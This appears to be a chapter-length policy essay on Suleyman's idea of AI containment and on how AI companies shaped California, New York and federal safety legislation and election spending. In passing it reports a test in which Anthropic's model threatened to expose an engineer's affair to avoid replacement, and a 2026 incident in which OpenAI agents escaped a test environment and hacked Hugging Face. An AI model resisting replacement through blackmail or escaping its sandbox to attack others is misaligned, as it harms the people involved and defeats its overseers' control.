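Nuclear history gives some support to controls on training AI models, but very little to controls on a model that has already leaked. Training a frontier model resembles enriching uranium because it takes tens of thousands of specialized chips from very few suppliers. Suleyman told Axios that people can keep control of AI because it runs on physical chips and cables. Once a company has trained a model, however, anyone who obtains the weights can copy them and run them on far less hardware.

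Most of the book's cases concern the spread of existing inventions. They offer much less evidence on whether anyone has to build a more powerful version, a decision that only a handful of companies can make for frontier models. Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8* of an online book, similarly argues that artificial general intelligence is not inevitable and proposes ways to prevent it. Suleyman's evidence supports the modest claim that useful inventions are hard to keep secret or scarce, but it doesn't show that Inflection, or any other company, had to train its next model.

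### Kennan's word

*The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* (Shapiro, 2023) begins with George Kennan, the American diplomat who cabled Washington from Moscow in February 1946. Kennan warned that the Soviet Union was inherently expansionist and urged his government to resist its attempts to gain influence. That strategy became known as containment. Suleyman told Axios that keeping control of AI will take the same kind of long-range plan, though he said he does not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary.

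The comparison with Cold War containment is awkward for Suleyman because his company made the technology he wanted to contain and needed more people to use it, whereas the United States opposed Soviet power from outside and earned nothing from its growth. Kennan's word also implies that the thing to be contained already exists. That suits a debate about limiting AI's spread, but it draws attention away from whether to build the next model.

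Nuclear power, where engineers also speak of containment, is a better comparison. A reactor's owner builds a thick structure around a machine that earns it money, and a regulator can order the owner to shut the machine down. Aviation, Suleyman's favourite example, works the same way. He told Axios that aircraft are "unbelievably safe" because of a very strict licensing regime. A company can reasonably promise to contain its own product, provided that someone outside the company can shut the product down.

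### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection announced in June 2023, ten weeks before the book appeared, that it had raised 1.3 billion dollars from Microsoft, Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Schmidt. It was also assembling 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the most sought-after hardware for training AI. The book's website, *The Coming Wave*, displays praise from Gates and Schmidt and identifies them by their roles at Microsoft and Google, without mentioning that both had put money into the author's company. (Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose story about the oceans Hogarth had used, also praised it, as "a practical and optimistic roadmap".)

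Suleyman's licensing proposal would have affected this company. He told Axios that the reasoning behind export controls on China could also apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. The company had just secured 22,000 scarce chips, so it had less to fear from such a limit than a company still looking for them. The capture theory therefore fits this remark better than most of what Altman told the Senate.

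His timing would also have suited Inflection. He saw no real harm from AI at that stage. He said he would rather act too early than too late, but he expected companies to welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than those of the day. If he meant training computation, 100 times the estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁷ calculations. Less than two months later, President Biden's order set its reporting threshold at a twentieth of that.

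Suleyman also told Axios that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of older technology companies because they had "all set up public benefit corporations". Directors of such a company may weigh a public purpose against profit, which is the idea behind the fifth step. In March 2024, within seven months of the book's publication, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about 650 million dollars, mainly to license its models. Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation did not stop its founders from leaving to develop AI for an ordinary corporation.

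Suleyman's interests have grown at Microsoft as he has gained more freedom to build AI. Bloomberg (2025) reported that the company's deal with OpenAI had limited his work until a revised agreement allowed him to announce new goals. One is what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. Hogarth sold shares when he took a public post. Suleyman has not publicly made a comparable sacrifice, although he has never held a post that required one.

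### Pérez-Urbina's study of seven leaders

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, compared Suleyman's writing with that of his peers. The study began with 19 people who direct the funding and development of AI, including the heads of leading AI companies, partners in venture capital firms, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pérez-Urbina collected 32 book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017. He narrowed these to 14 texts, two by each of the seven people who had written most and most often: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Suleyman, Sundar Pichai of Google, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

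The "doctrine" in the title is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed this trust, such as promises of a near-utopian future, and sentences that resisted it, such as admissions of risk or proposals for non-technological remedies. He gave each label a weight of one or two and counted labels per 1,000 words to compare texts of different lengths. A text's score is its total for the doctrine minus its total against it.

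In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences with a weight of two and four with a weight of one. That is three and two per 1,000 words, which gives 6 + 2 = 8 points. The way the text answers critics adds 2 points, for a total of 10. The text also has 5 points on the other side, so its final score is 10 − 5 = 5. A second measure, balance, divides the smaller total by the sum of both, which here gives 5/15, or a third, compared with a half for a perfectly balanced text.

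Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and four of those five also became less balanced. Only Suleyman's score fell after ChatGPT came out. Pérez-Urbina classes his later text as "benign techno-optimism", which combines great hopes for technology with non-technical remedies and explicitly denies that progress is inevitable.

Thirteen of the 14 texts followed an admission of risk with a passage that defended technology, played down the risk or offered more technology as the solution. The exception, Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", admitted no risks. Pérez-Urbina considers the pattern insidious because readers who see it often may come to see more technology as the only sensible response to harm.

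The finding about change over time is weaker than it looks. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after it. Altman's two texts appeared two months apart. Suleyman's are the fourth chapter of *The Coming Wave*, on what AI can do, and "Containment for AI", a *Foreign Affairs* article on governance published four months later. A chapter about capabilities will naturally sound more enthusiastic about technology than an article about controlling it, and a comparison with the book's last chapter might have shown no fall in enthusiasm. Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between an author's texts may reflect the audience and occasion rather than a change of mind.

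The weights also affect the result, because admitting a risk earns one point against the doctrine while proposing a technical solution earns two points for it. An author who writes one sentence about engineered pathogens and another asking for better safety engineering ends up on the doctrine's side, even if the engineering would work. This penalises Suleyman's first step and most AI safety research. Pérez-Urbina seems to have labelled the texts alone, as Leach did with the Senate hearings. He leaves out interviews and social media, so the sample contains nothing by Musk, and he doesn't claim to measure any effect on policy. The study is best read as a careful description of 14 texts, and its most useful finding is how regularly these authors follow a warning with a case for building more.

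### The proposal for a scientific panel

Six weeks after the book came out, Suleyman and Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, a much milder measure than a licence, in the Financial Times article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). They based it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. The panel would report on what AI models could do, what risks they posed and where they might be in three years. It would do no research of its own and recommend no policies. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted lawmakers to have this information before they "charge head first into over-regulating".

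Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the design. Its seven authors included Schmidt and Dario Amodei. They wanted the panel to have secure funding and be free from commercial bias, but also to respect corporate intellectual property and avoid acquiring regulatory authority. Such a panel could have given governments better information than they had in 2023, but it would not have restricted Inflection or Anthropic.

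Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon backed a similar body, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. In the opinion piece *AI hysteria is out of control* (spiked, 2023), a critic predicted that the panel would only give official standing to experts' fears and lead to terrible regulation.

Governments created bodies similar to the one Suleyman and Schmidt wanted. On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak said he would propose a global expert panel inspired by the IPCC, which led to the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel's remit is wider than Suleyman and Schmidt wanted, since it covers the benefits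 and social effects of AI as well as safety, but it excludes military uses.

Although the resemblance is close and Sunak spoke a week after the Financial Times article, the idea was older. France and Canada had announced plans for an international AI panel modelled on the IPCC in 2018, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a similar body on 13 September 2023, five weeks before Suleyman and Schmidt did. The UN's own advisers on AI recommended the panel in 2024 after a long consultation. Suleyman and Schmidt probably helped make the idea familiar at the Bletchley Park summit, but the UN would very likely have set up its panel without them.

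### Containment in law

"Containment" does not seem to have become a legal term for AI in any major jurisdiction, but some laws include parts of what Suleyman meant by it. The European Union's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to halt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, and it lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. The stop button requirement was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, more than two years before the book. The American chip controls that Suleyman cites as a way to slow AI down also predate the book, having been introduced in October 2022.

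Full containment, in which a state could prevent or shut down the most powerful AI, does not exist. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* that no country had a law specifically about superintelligence, although there were proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence anyway, because it lacked the power supply and data centres and because its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. Such containment would be accidental, and it would end if Britain built the data centres and changed its copyright law.

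### Microsoft's draft code and Suleyman's remarks in late 2026

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported that the code is meant to steer the company towards a "humanist" approach, centred on control of the models and putting people first. It sets out a clear chain of command and a set of constraints.

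The code covers only how Microsoft develops its own models, so as a form of containment it belongs mainly to the first of the ten steps. Microsoft wrote the code and can change it, and it gives no outsider the legal power to inspect a model or switch it off. Suleyman asked for more on the day the code came out. He told Herrera that "now's the time for coordination", meaning that companies should disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. But he declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact, and he listed several obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside companies, starting with the difficulty of finding a neutral one.

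Suleyman's description of the danger had changed since 2023, when he told Axios that people should treat AI as a regular invention and stop mystifying it. In September 2026 he warned of a "silicon species" that could rival humans (Euronews, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reported his claim that Anthropic's way of training its model Claude could make AI impossible to control. He objects to Anthropic's interest in whether Claude has feelings because he thinks a model that first considers how it feels will be harder to direct. The worry may be technically sound, but Suleyman sells a competing product, although Microsoft also has money in Anthropic after agreeing in November 2025 to invest up to 5 billion dollars in it.

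Suleyman has become less specific about regulation. Gao (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, reported in September that he thought people should not automatically see regulation as bad, which falls far short of asking for licensing as strict as aviation's. In an interview with Axios on 30 November, when other AI companies were also publishing statements on safety, he called for more safeguards and restrictions on AI models and said of any model that its makers cannot align, "we should stop entirely" (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). He did not say who would decide that a company had failed to meet this strict standard.

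A week later, at a conference in San Francisco, he said that safety, alignment and containment were "the only thing that matters". *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the most advanced models. The reason he gave was the high cost of being at the frontier, though the delay might also reflect restraint. He added that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". In 2023 he had expected companies to welcome government involvement once models reached 100 times the scale of that year's.

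## The California and New York safety bills and what the warners did about them

In 2026 Suleyman asked for tougher rules without naming a threshold or a regulator, but lawmakers have to specify such details in a bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to require developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Executives who had said they wanted regulation had to decide whether to support it. They faced the same choice over two later laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and over repeated attempts in Washington to stop states from regulating AI.

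### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than 100 million dollars to train. President Biden's executive order used the same calculation threshold. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost of more than 10 million dollars. Start-ups that could not afford training on that scale would have been exempt.

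The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Damage on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision and the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

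Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted version and show the full one to the state's attorney general on request. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. Other clauses protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and provided for a public computing cluster for researchers.

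Developers would not need a licence and would judge for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, though the attorney general could sue if they broke the law. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the requirements "not onerous" and noted that the shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The version it examined allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum fines were about $10 million and $30 million.

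### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

By the end of August 2024, most of the prominent companies and scientists had taken a position on the California bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Anthropic (2024) explained its view in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, which Amodei signed. The main scientific endorsement came from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, together with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024).

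| Who | Position | Stated reason | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | The federal government should regulate AI, and the bill created legal uncertainty | Developed models of the kind covered |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Developed such models and already had a safety policy |
| Google | Critical | Raised concerns in a letter to Wiener; trade groups it belonged to said the bill would harm innovation | Developed such models |
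| Meta | Critical | The bill would make California unfavourable to AI development | Developed such models and let others download them |
| Elon Musk | For | Governments should regulate AI like any other product that might endanger the public | Owned xAI, which was building a huge computing cluster |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | The bill would burden start-ups and open models; the law should punish misuse instead | Invested in AI start-ups |
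| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | For | The bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation | No AI company to run |
| Fei-Fei Li of Stanford | Against | The bill would hurt open models and academic research | Had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz |
| Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor | Against | Lawmakers should regulate uses of AI, not the technology | Ran a fund that invested in AI companies |

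OpenAI's objection was consistent with Altman's testimony in one respect, since he had asked Congress, not the states, to create an agency. But Congress had passed nothing in the 15 months since, and SB 1047 required much less than the licence he had proposed. A company that wanted strict federal rules could have accepted a milder state law in the meantime. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made an argument similar to OpenAI's, calling the bill premature and a duplicate of federal work. In the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, critics complained that much of the industry had fought even this narrow bill "with all their might".

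Musk called his endorsement a "tough call". In 2017 he had predicted that most AI companies would complain about regulation but his would not, and on this bill he was right. The law would have applied to both xAI and OpenAI, which he was suing at the time, so it could have hurt his own company as well as a rival.

Several well-known scientists who opposed the bill had financial ties to the industry, including Li, Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun, but some academics without such ties also worried about losing access to open models. The bill's supporters had interests too. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI models. He gave up his shares that summer after critics pointed out that mandatory audits might bring the company business.

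Democrats were also divided. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill. On 19 August, after Wiener had amended it, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but wrote that "substantial problems" remained with the bill's basic design.

### What changed after Anthropic's first letter

Anthropic sent the legislature a letter in July 2024 offering support if lawmakers amended the bill. Wiener amended it extensively on 15 August, and Bustamante attributes the changes to "industry advice". The table compares the June version with the final one.

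| Subject | June 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division, supervised by a board | The division disappears; the board remains, and an existing state agency takes over some of the division's powers |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| False statements to the state | Possible prosecution for perjury | No perjury penalty |
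| Outside audits | From 2028, by auditors whom the state accredits | Every year from 2026, but developers need not follow the auditor's recommendations |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered above 3 × 10²⁵ calculations | Covered only if fine-tuning also costs more than 10 million dollars |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Still required, despite Anthropic's objection |

The most important change concerned when the state could penalize a developer. Anthropic wanted the state to have much less power to penalize a developer that had released a model under a careless safety protocol if nobody had yet been hurt, because it thought officials could not yet know which precautions work. It preferred that a company with a poor protocol face greater liability if a catastrophe followed. Wiener accepted much of this, although the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation before any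 harm occurred.

In its letter of 21 August, Anthropic described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The timing of the amendments and their match with the company's requests are good evidence that it influenced the bill, although other critics had asked for some of the same changes. Most of the amendments weakened the state's powers, with the main exception being the earlier start for audits.

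Anthropic's letter called the bill's burden "feasible" for companies like itself and complained that some competitors had no safety policy or only a vague one. A law requiring such policies would have been harder on those competitors, as the former congressional staffer had suggested to Wei and colleagues. But Google and OpenAI also had such policies and neither supported the bill, so this advantage cannot fully explain Anthropic's position. Amodei did not formally endorse the bill, writing that "we are not certain of this". He also described its whistleblower protections as too broad, an objection that sits awkwardly with the company's call for more transparency.

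### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the technology industry lobbied intensely to stop the bill, partly because it could have set a national standard. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models because of their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and ignored whether a model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

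Newsom rejected opponents' arguments that California had to leave the subject to Washington and that the state could wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Zvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply, argues that most of the bill only required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

Newsom's main argument, that small models may be equally dangerous, is hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later. The obvious response to that danger is to cover more small models, but the law uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, which exempts even more developers from its main duties. He was probably more worried about the burden on large companies, whose taxes and jobs matter a great deal to California, than about the missing coverage of small ones.

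### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. They recommended that the state require companies to disclose how they manage risks and then check those disclosures. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, along these lines. He credited the experts in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

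New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes had written a stronger bill, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after its sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
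|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | The same |
| Developers with the most duties | Yearly revenue above 500 million dollars | The same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model; protect some whistleblowers | Register with the state; publish a safety framework; report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
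| Maximum fine | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both laws cover catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes New York's definition, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Developers below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about covered models and report serious incidents.

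The industry won important concessions in both states. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Late amendments also limited the law's main whistleblower protections to employees whose job is to manage serious risks (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). New York's legislature had approved fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. A fine of 1 million dollars is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company with full duties, and 0.005 percent for one that earns 20 billion.

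Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, before the final vote. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic was more supportive, but it accepted less than it had wanted a year earlier. In its letter on SB 1047, it had warned that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak safety practices and risk only public disapproval, and had asked for "harder incentives" such as liability. SB 53 fines companies that break their own published frameworks, but it does little about those that promise very little.

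Anthropic was also wary of the RAISE Act. Its co-founder Jack Clark worried in June 2025 that the state could impose huge fines for minor technical violations. After Hochul secured the changes, Anthropic and OpenAI spoke favourably of the law while asking for a federal standard.

The two laws draw heavily on policies that companies had already written, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had feared that lawmakers would start from such documents. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

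### Enforcement by late 2026

SB 53's first serious test came in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical incident when someone dies or is physically injured. SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly, as one that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acts in ways its user did not request. The hack might well have met that definition. Wiener told Pho that the state should have kept SB 1047.

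California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In early December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

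New York was still preparing. Its new AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Governor Hochul said then that the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", similar to the shutdown duty in SB 1047. The office opened registration on 10 November, and Chip Dispatch expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the companies that had to sign up by 1 January (*New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The public will not see the companies' incident reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

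### Amodei's essay and the vote of 99 to 1

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Overriding state laws with federal law in this way is called preemption. Supporters, like Altman, disliked having 50 different sets of state rules, and they argued that such rules would help China.

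Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times essay on 5 June. He described a test in which Anthropic's model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair when faced with replacement, and he also mentioned worrying results from OpenAI and Google. He argued that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument" because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. He warned that if Congress stopped the states without passing a law of its own, nobody would be able to act. He proposed a national standard that would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for dangers and what they do about them.

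The essay went against Anthropic's most immediate interest, since the ban would have freed it from state rules too. But the standard Amodei proposed would have required little change from Anthropic, which already published such information. He also suggested that a federal standard could replace state laws, so he accepted preemption in principle and disagreed with other executives mainly about whether a federal law had to come first.

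The ban had many other opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors objected in June. Senator Josh Hawley opposed it, as did child safety groups, unions and hundreds of state legislators. AI Now campaigned against it but also rejected remedies like Amodei's as too weak. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, written by AI Now staff for Tech Policy Press, called for firm bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before release and strict antitrust enforcement.

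Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for child safety and musicians' rights. She then withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The ban would very likely have failed without Amodei's essay. The essay appeared almost four weeks before the vote, but the attorneys general had acted before then, and Blackburn was concerned about children and musicians, not dangerous models. The essay probably helped some senators answer the claim that the whole industry wanted the ban, but the Senate did nothing about Amodei's transparency standard.

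Amodei's position drew criticism from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who in October 2025 accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state legislation. The revenue thresholds in SB 53 make the accusation less plausible, since they spare the start-ups that Sacks said he wanted to protect.

### The executive order and later attempts at preemption

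Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill in late 2025 but could not get enough support. On 11 December, Trump instead signed an executive order. In it, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. He also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but allow some for child protection.

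A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order depended on lawsuits, pressure and Congress. In *Effective Accelerationism Has Joined the Culture War*, a newsletter hostile to the order, arcanistzed interpreted the order as an attempt to remove safety rules for the sake of a race with China. That reasoning is close to what Schmidt had argued for years, although he had not campaigned against these laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

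In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national law preempting many state rules, and new federal bills followed in December. Meanwhile Illinois had passed its law and New York was registering companies, so the threat of preemption had not stopped the largest Democratic states from regulating AI.

### Political money

Both sides also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it sought a single, light federal framework in place of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

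These sums were far larger than the companies' lobbying budgets. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025, so Anthropic's single gift was more than six times what it spent on lobbying that year. Meta spent over $26 million on lobbying in 2025, across AI and other issues.

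Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's author, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026) tracked the money in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and the Public First network together spent 50.7 million dollars in the primaries, including 21.3 million (42 percent) to support or oppose Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

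OpenAI's conduct does not match its words very well. The company had spoken favourably of the amended RAISE Act, yet its president, Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign against the man who wrote it. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but voters and legislators could reasonably conclude that supporting such a law was risky, whatever the company's official position.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of direct spending by all AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The network had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group said broke federal disclosure rules.

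The industry did poorly in the November elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans the AI groups backed also lost. Public First, which was not a neutral judge, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

The most widely quoted total, $250 million, combines spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups. Crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of it, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) also counted the two industries together, and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to produce a result. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races. A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), puts the crypto groups' failed general-election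 bets on competitive races and underdogs at $69.5 million, so most of the loss was theirs.

The election was not a clear vote for AI safety laws either. Democrats won control of Congress, which would have hurt any group that backed many Republicans. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasizes anger about data centres, and voters who object to their noise and to higher electricity bills may have no opinion on safety frameworks. Bores lost his primary, which was the most direct test of whether donors could use campaign spending to punish a legislator for regulating frontier models.

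### Does safety language work against regulation?

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety to escape oversight. It builds on the work of legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how software can reduce the burden of obeying the law. Technology can do this by moving an activity outside existing rules (avoidance) or by influencing future rules (change).

Their examples of avoidance mostly involve privacy. Google told the European Commission in 2021 that some privacy techniques would prevent it from demonstrating compliance with proposed rules on training data. One is federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices so that the company never holds their data. This may give users real privacy, but it also leaves regulators without data to inspect.

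As examples of change, Yew and Judge examine open models, safety tests and alignment techniques. They argue that companies present their tests as rigorous, so the public can trust voluntary promises that depend on them, but also call the science of testing "nascent", which makes binding rules seem premature. In their account, governments and universities then help develop the science, often with industry money, and their involvement makes the voluntary system look more respectable. Yew and Judge are interested in how the tests affect regulation, and do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith.

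One of Yew and Judge's main pieces of evidence is weaker than it seems. They quote Amodei's remark that the state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", which comes from a list of SB 1047's benefits in Anthropic's August 2024 letter. In his next sentence, he argues that the young science is also a reason to push companies to improve it, and he then praises the bill for creating "real incentives" to do so. Yew and Judge quote part of that sentence later, but they leave out that he was describing the advantages of a binding law.

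The same letter contains better evidence for their case. Anthropic wrote that the proposed regulator's approach was "too rigid, given the nascent state of AI technology", and by then Wiener had removed that regulator from the bill. A safety company had successfully used the immaturity of the science to weaken oversight.

The best-documented case of influence concerns open models. Google asked for an exemption for open-source software in the European Union's AI Act, and the final law contains one. But companies mostly justified open models as good for innovation, not safety. The arguments against SB 1047 were also largely about innovation, legal uncertainty and the proper role of Congress. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies a different danger, the belief that a country must remove safeguards to beat its rivals. That belief was much more prominent in the fight over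 preemption than any claim that tests were immature.

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic, which uses safety language the most, was also the large developer most favourable to binding laws. Andreessen Horowitz, which dismisses much of the talk about catastrophe, was among the fiercest opponents. This behaviour also does not fit very well with the theory that safety language mainly serves to prevent regulation, since we would then expect Anthropic to have fought hardest against such laws.

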